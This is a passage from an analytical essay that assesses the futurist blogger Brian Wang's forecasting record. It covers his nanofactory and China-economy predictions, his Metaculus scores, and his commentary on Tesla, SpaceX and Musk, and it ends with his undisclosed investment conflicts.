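In the nanofactory essay, Wang predicted the first nanofactory within five to fifteen years, or between 2011 and 2021. The list from two months earlier gives 2015–2023 for an "introductory nanofactory". Both periods have passed without one.

Wang dated each step, so the list shows where the forecast went wrong. He expected the first tool for building diamond structures in 2007–2008, a rechargeable one in 2008–2010, arrays of such tools in 2009–2011 and automated microscopes that could perform thousands of operations a second in 2010–2012. In August 2008, when the first tool was nearly overdue, Moriarty had only just received his grant to test the idea. Each later step depended on earlier ones, and Wang had allowed only two or three years for each, so a long delay at the start should have pushed back all the later steps.

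Wang expected molecular nanotechnology to produce over half of all electronic goods by 2025, along with spacecraft that could reach Mars in one to three days. He predicted lunar bases with 10,000 people in 2020–2025 and a crewed trip to Mars in 2021–2026. Nobody lives on the Moon, and nobody has set out for Mars, with less than a month left in the period he gave for that trip. Several of these errors come from one mistaken assumption about when nanofactories would arrive.

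Wang also expected nanofactories to come before AI that could match people across a broad range of tasks. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, he explained that engineers would probably need nanofactory-level technology to reverse engineer the human brain. Instead, AI came first. AI systems now converse, write software and do mathematics better than most people. Their developers trained artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, using conventional chips, rather than copying a brain. Wang had allowed for another route in March, when he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human) in 2012–2017, possibly years before the first nanofactory.

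### China's economy

Wang made three forecasts about the size of China's economy. The first was too cautious and the other two were too bold. In 2006 he expected China to become the world's second largest economy at market exchange rates in 2013–2015, but it overtook Japan in 2010.

He also expected China to become the largest economy by purchasing power parity in 2009–2012. This measure adjusts for price differences between countries, which raises China's total because prices there are lower. IEEE Spectrum's *China as the New No. 1?* cites World Bank figures that had China less than 1% behind the United States in 2013 and about 4% ahead in 2014. Wang was two years early, which is close for a forecast made eight years before.

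By 2011 his tables showed China's economy passing that of the United States at exchange rates in 2016 to 2018. The United States was still the largest economy in 2016, with over 24% of world output, according to World Bank figures in the World Economic Forum's *The world's top economy* (2016). On the World Bank's figures, China's output was about 60% of the American total that year, about two-thirds in 2018 and roughly three-quarters in 2021. That share has since fallen.

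Wang had some basis for the forecast when he made it. In 2010 China's economy was about 40% the size of the American one. To catch up in six to eight years, it had to grow 12 to 16% a year faster than the American economy in dollar terms. Over the previous five years, it had grown about 18% a year faster. Real growth, inflation and a rising yuan had all raised China's growth in dollar terms. But real growth then slowed, and from 2014 the yuan lost value against the dollar.

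### The Metaculus record

Wang gave no probabilities for these forecasts, so a reader can't tell whether he was more confident of a 10-petaflop computer than of limb regrowth. Metaculus avoids this problem because its users give probabilities for future events and are scored on the results. Wang has reported ranking 47th of about 5,000 forecasters there, with a Brier score of 0.088.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives an event a 98% chance scores (1 − 0.98)², or 0.0004, if it happens and 0.98², or about 0.96, if it doesn't.

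A low average can come largely from easy questions. If 65% of a forecaster's questions each scored 0.0004, the other 35% would have to average (0.088 − 0.65 × 0.0004) ÷ 0.35, or about 0.25, to produce an overall average of 0.088. That is no better than answering 50% every time. Nothing indicates that Wang's questions divided this way, and a real score is harder to break down by question because Metaculus averages a user's forecasts over the time a question is open.

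For the same reason, scores on different questions can't be compared directly. A forecaster who knows an event's true probability *p* will still score *p*(1 − *p*) on average. That is about 0.02 for a 98% event but 0.21 for a 70% event, so a perfect forecaster of hard questions can look worse than a mediocre forecaster of easy ones. The combined forecast of all Metaculus users scored 0.127 across all questions, according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. Wang's 0.088 is better, but he chose which questions to answer and when. A fair comparison would use his forecasts and the crowd's on the same questions at the same times.

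*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* explains that Metaculus rankings combine accuracy with factors such as activity, so an active user can finish above a more accurate one who answers less often. Finishing 47th still takes sustained effort and reasonable judgement, and it is better evidence of forecasting skill than a list reviewed by its own author.

According to NextBigFuture, Wang also took part for two years in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The project called its best forecasters "superforecasters", but Wang's biography doesn't include that title.

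Success on Metaculus is also weaker evidence of skill at the long-range forecasts for which Wang is best known. The Metaculus crowd's average score was 0.112 a month before questions closed and 0.145 a year before. On the eight questions with forecasts from five years ahead, it was 0.278, worse than forecasting 50% each time. Eight questions is a small sample, but most of the forecasts on the 2006 list were for at least five years ahead.

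## Commentary on Tesla, SpaceX and Elon Musk

Many of Wang's recent forecasts depend on Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Most cover only the next few years, so they are easier to check than Wang's forecasts about nanofactories. They are harder to attribute, because Musk constantly announces dates and targets, and Wang repeats some of them and bases calculations on others.

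### From rockets to robotaxis

Wang's commentary on Musk's companies began with SpaceX. An early NextBigFuture post on the Falcon Heavy, a large rocket that SpaceX announced in April 2011, seems to draw on *The SpaceX Falcon Heavy Booster* by Strickland (2011). Strickland expected the rocket to carry twice the space shuttle's payload for about a fifteenth of the cost of a shuttle launch. SpaceX had advertised a price of $80 million to $125 million and hoped to fly in about 2013. The price proved accurate, but the rocket did not fly until February 2018.

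By the end of that year Wang was building his own financial models. In *I Figured Out Elon Musk, SpaceX and Starlink*, which the blogger arclein reposted in December 2018, he started from SpaceX's revenue of $2.5 billion for the year and assumed that it could reuse the first stages of its Falcon 9 four times through most of 2019. This was slightly early, since no first stage made a fifth flight until March 2020. But by June 2026 one booster had flown 35 missions, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn’t happened yet*.

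Wang was also early to treat Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as central to the company's finances. In December 2018, Starlink consisted of two test satellites. In 2025 it brought in $11.4 billion, compared with $4.1 billion from launches, according to prospectus figures cited in hicagr's *Elon's Misunderstood "Machine"*.

Tesla seems to have become a regular subject for Wang later. In September 2023 he compared Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software, with Amazon's cloud computing business, and by spring 2024 he was making videos with Tesla commentators.

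### Videos and the Amazon comparison

Wang recorded videos with the Tesla commentators Herbert Ong and Randy Kirk in April and May 2024. Ong is known as "The $TSLA Milestones Guy", after Tesla's stock symbol (Ong, 2023). His show follows events that might move the share price and introduces "the key people in the Tesla community". Many of Wang's viewers there probably own Tesla shares or are thinking of buying some. Wang also posts on X, formerly Twitter, as @nextbigfuture, an account that his blog already listed in 2012.

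Wang discussed the Amazon comparison on Ong's show. According to the episode notes on My Podcast Data, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had grown to 70% of the company's operating profit, so Amazon's shares were worth about four times what they would have been without it. The notes compare this with what FSD might do for Tesla's shares.

The arithmetic is roughly right. Without AWS, Amazon would have had 30% of its profit, so if investors valued every dollar of profit equally, the shares would be worth 3.3 times as much with AWS as without it. For the ratio to be four, investors would have to value a dollar of AWS profit about 30% more than a dollar from the rest of the company, which is plausible for a faster-growing business.

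The comparison itself is weaker because by 2023 AWS had been selling a working service for 17 years, while FSD still needed a driver to watch the road. The large profits investors hoped for depended on removing that driver. The Amazon figures show how much a successful second business can add to a share price, but not whether Tesla would have one.

### Would Tesla stop selling cars?

Wang does not always take the most optimistic view of Tesla. In April 2024 he argued against the idea that the company would stop selling cars to the public and only run its own robotaxis, or driverless taxis. The idea has some logic, since a carmaker may do better by keeping a car that can earn fares all day than by selling it.

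But Tesla would have to pay for the cars it kept. It delivered about 1.8 million vehicles in 2023, at a production cost of roughly $36,000 each, or $65 billion in total. At the end of that year it had $29 billion in cash and investments. Without income from sales, this would have covered less than six months of production. Tesla could have borrowed more or built fewer cars, but a sudden switch would have been very risky.

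Musk's stated plan was also closer to Wang's position. In April 2024 he described it to investors as a mixture of Airbnb and Uber. Tesla would own some robotaxis, and customers would own the rest and add them to the network when they weren't using them. A year later he sounded closer to the view Wang had rejected. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk’s robotaxi could be Tesla’s final all-new EV*, quoted him as predicting that "most people are not going to buy cars". But this is a forecast of what customers will want, and a company that believes it can still sell cars.

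Wang has been right so far. *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Tesla delivered 418,200 vehicles in the last quarter of 2025 and that car sales were still its main source of money. Wang's view will be properly tested only if Tesla has a robotaxi fleet that earns enough to replace those sales.

### Musk's dates for Tesla

Wang's November 2025 article is closer to a news bulletin, relaying dates for three products: FSD; the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel; and Optimus, a humanoid robot. If such dates slip, the mistake is mainly Musk's, but a writer who relays them can warn readers that he has missed many earlier targets. In 2017, for example, Musk wanted Tesla to be building 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December, but the company didn't reach that rate until the following summer.

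Musk had said Cybercab production would start in April 2026. In January 2026, he added that early production of the Cybercab and Optimus would be "agonizingly slow" because almost every part and manufacturing step was new, but would eventually become "insanely fast". The Information's *Tesla Readies August Launch of Cybercab, Its Robotaxi Without a Steering Wheel* reported plans for an August launch, and Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Austin, Texas, on September 4.

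The Cybercab did arrive in 2026, but on a very small scale. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Tesla Investors Disturbed by Cybercab's Obvious Lack of Progress* that the cars were few and could operate only within a limited part of Austin. Tesla had to fit steering wheels and hire drivers for tests in New York. The fund manager Gary Black called the launch event "largely a bust".

Optimus was further behind. Musk had promised low production by 2025, for use in Tesla's own factories, and hoped for high production in 2026, when other companies could use the robots too. But in January 2026 he still described the slow early stage as yet to come.

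The evidence on FSD is mixed. In February 2026 the blogger DSHR (2026) cited a Tesla filing with California's utilities regulator showing that the company's "Robotaxi" service still relied on human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators. In Austin the human sat in the passenger seat or followed in another car. Tesla presented the extra people as an advantage over its driverless rival Waymo, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A service that employs human drivers can't show that the software is ready to work alone, though the drivers may well cope better with a blackout. The Cybercab rides that began in September are better evidence of progress, but a small fleet in one part of one city provides little data on rare accidents.

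Supporters and sceptics mostly agree on these facts but disagree about what follows from them. Musk argues that production follows an S-curve, starting slowly and then growing rapidly. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, wrote in January that Tesla's market value could reach $2 trillion within a year, or $3 trillion by the end of 2026 if everything went well, as it began to produce robots and self-driving cars in volume. The sceptical investors whom Tangermann quotes recommended selling because Tesla was spending more cash than it earned and faced growing competition and regulatory delays. A small fleet in September 2026 is consistent with both views, since the slow start of an S-curve looks much like a product that isn't working. But the Cybercab's small launch counts against Ives's expectation of volume production within the year.

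### The dispute with Neil deGrasse Tyson

In September 2024 Wang accused Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs New York's Hayden Planetarium, of bias against SpaceX. Tyson has argued for years that private companies will not lead the way to Mars because the first trip would be expensive and dangerous and would offer investors no return. He expects governments to go first and companies to follow once the risks are known.

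Even if Tyson is biased, his argument could be correct, and SpaceX's history partly supports both men. Sathiaseelan (2026), of Cambridge Judge Business School, credits the company's reusable rockets and frequent launches with cutting the advertised cost of reaching orbit by a factor of about twenty. That is a huge achievement for a private company, and it is unfair to play it down. But Sathiaseelan also traces commercial spaceflight to reforms at NASA, which began to buy services at fixed prices. Government money helped create the market in which SpaceX succeeded. As Tyson argues, there is no similar market for trips to Mars yet.

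### Ten thousand launches a year

Wang's March 2026 article projects how often SpaceX will launch rockets and how much AI computing it could put in orbit. The two subjects had become linked when SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, in a deal that took effect on February 2. When Musk announced the merger, he calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton providing 100 kilowatts of computing power, would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually. This would take 10,000 launches a year if Starship, the reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, carried 100 tons at a time.

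Wang's article also gives Musk's target of 10,000 launches in 2030, along with Wang's own projection. It refers to one assumption as "your" assumption without saying whose it is, so readers can't judge how much weight it deserves.

SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025, according to the investment data company PitchBook (2026), or about one every two days. Ten thousand a year would mean one every 53 minutes. To reach that rate by 2030, the company would have to multiply its annual launches by about 2.3 every year for five years. Over the previous five years, they grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

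Even that comparison understates the difficulty. Almost all the launches in 2025 used the Falcon 9, which can never become cheap enough for this plan because it throws away its upper stage on every flight. Starship made only five flights that year, all of them tests. To go from five to 10,000 in five years, the number of flights would have to more than quadruple every year.

Experts who spoke to Scientific American just before SpaceX went public in June 2026 were divided about the pace. According to leaked documents, the company was aiming for a crewed Moon landing by September 2028, which would require a launch every four and a half hours, or about 1,950 a year, a fifth of the target in Wang's article. Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a public catalogue of objects in orbit, thought that Starship would work, but later than some of SpaceX's fans expect. The rocket engineer George Sowers worried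 about its repeated engine problems and the 14 refuellings in space that each lunar mission would need. Caleb Henry, of the research firm Quilty Space, was more impressed and argued that Musk could miss a goal by half or more and still be ahead of everyone else. That is a fair defence of Musk's ambition, since half of 10,000 launches would be nearly thirty times the 2025 total, but it is less help to a forecaster, who has to get the number and the date right.

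Keeping the computers working in orbit may be harder than launching them. Musk has proposed up to a million satellites for AI, compared with just over 10,000 in the Starlink network. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, noted that they would be larger than Starlink satellites and have more complicated cooling systems, which could fail in more ways. If 1% of a million failed in orbit, there would be 10,000 dead satellites. McDowell also doubted that the plan would be better for the environment than data centres on the ground, once the rockets, solar panels and satellite factories are included.

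SpaceX will also need a reason to launch so often. The satellite analyst Farrar (2026) examined claims that it could launch as many as 4,000 of its new V3 Starlink satellites in 2027. He calculated that this would take only about two launches a week but add capacity for around 40 million more customers, and that SpaceX would have to raise customer terminal production to about a million a week to connect them. Internet service could therefore account for perhaps a hundred launches a year. AI computing in orbit, which is not yet a business, would have to account for nearly all the rest of the 10,000 launches.

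Investors have nonetheless put a great deal of money into the idea. SpaceX's share sale was the largest in history and valued the company at close to $1.8 trillion, about 96 times its annual revenue of $18.7 billion. Sathiaseelan argues that the launch business is far too small to justify that price, and that investors are betting on what cheap launches make possible. Wang makes a similar bet in his article. The share sale shows that many investors agree with him, but it does not make an hourly launch schedule any more likely.

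### Investments and disclosure

Wang has a financial interest in these forecasts. A disclaimer on the Monte Jade speaker sheet describes him as an investor with stakes in Tesla, SpaceX and other stocks, funds and startups. It does not include the size of any stake or when he bought it. The sheet is also undated, so it is unclear from the sheet whether he owned part of SpaceX when he accused Tyson of bias against the company.

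None of the four articles from 2024 to 2026 carries this disclosure. Ong, by contrast, states in the show notes for his podcast, Brighter with Herbert (2023), that he owned Tesla shares when he published the episode. A similar sentence under each of Wang's articles would let readers take any financial interest into account.

Wang's shares give him a reason to notice good news and excuse delays, though they don't show that he is insincere. He may well have bought them because he believed the forecasts, and his blog is too small to have much effect on companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Owning shares in both companies also gives him an interest in dealings between them, such as the terms of a merger. SpaceX's president hinted at a merger with Tesla on the day SpaceX's shares began trading, according to a headline in Fortune (2026).

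Wang's work with startups may create a more serious conflict. According to the sheet, he invests his own money in young companies as an angel investor. He also raises funds for early-stage companies and is Head of Research for deep technology investments at Allocations, a firm that helps people set up private investment funds. His seat on the board of Monte Jade West matters less, though it connects him with technology companies and investors.

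A favourable post on NextBigFuture can do little for Tesla, but it could help an unknown company find investors. Wang often interviews the heads of startups. The sheet quotes none of them, but it reports praise from the chief executives of General Fusion, which is developing fusion power, and Sanctuary AI, which makes humanoid robots. It does not say whether he has invested in either company, and it names no startup in which he has a stake, so readers can't tell which of the blog's thousands of articles are about companies he partly owns.
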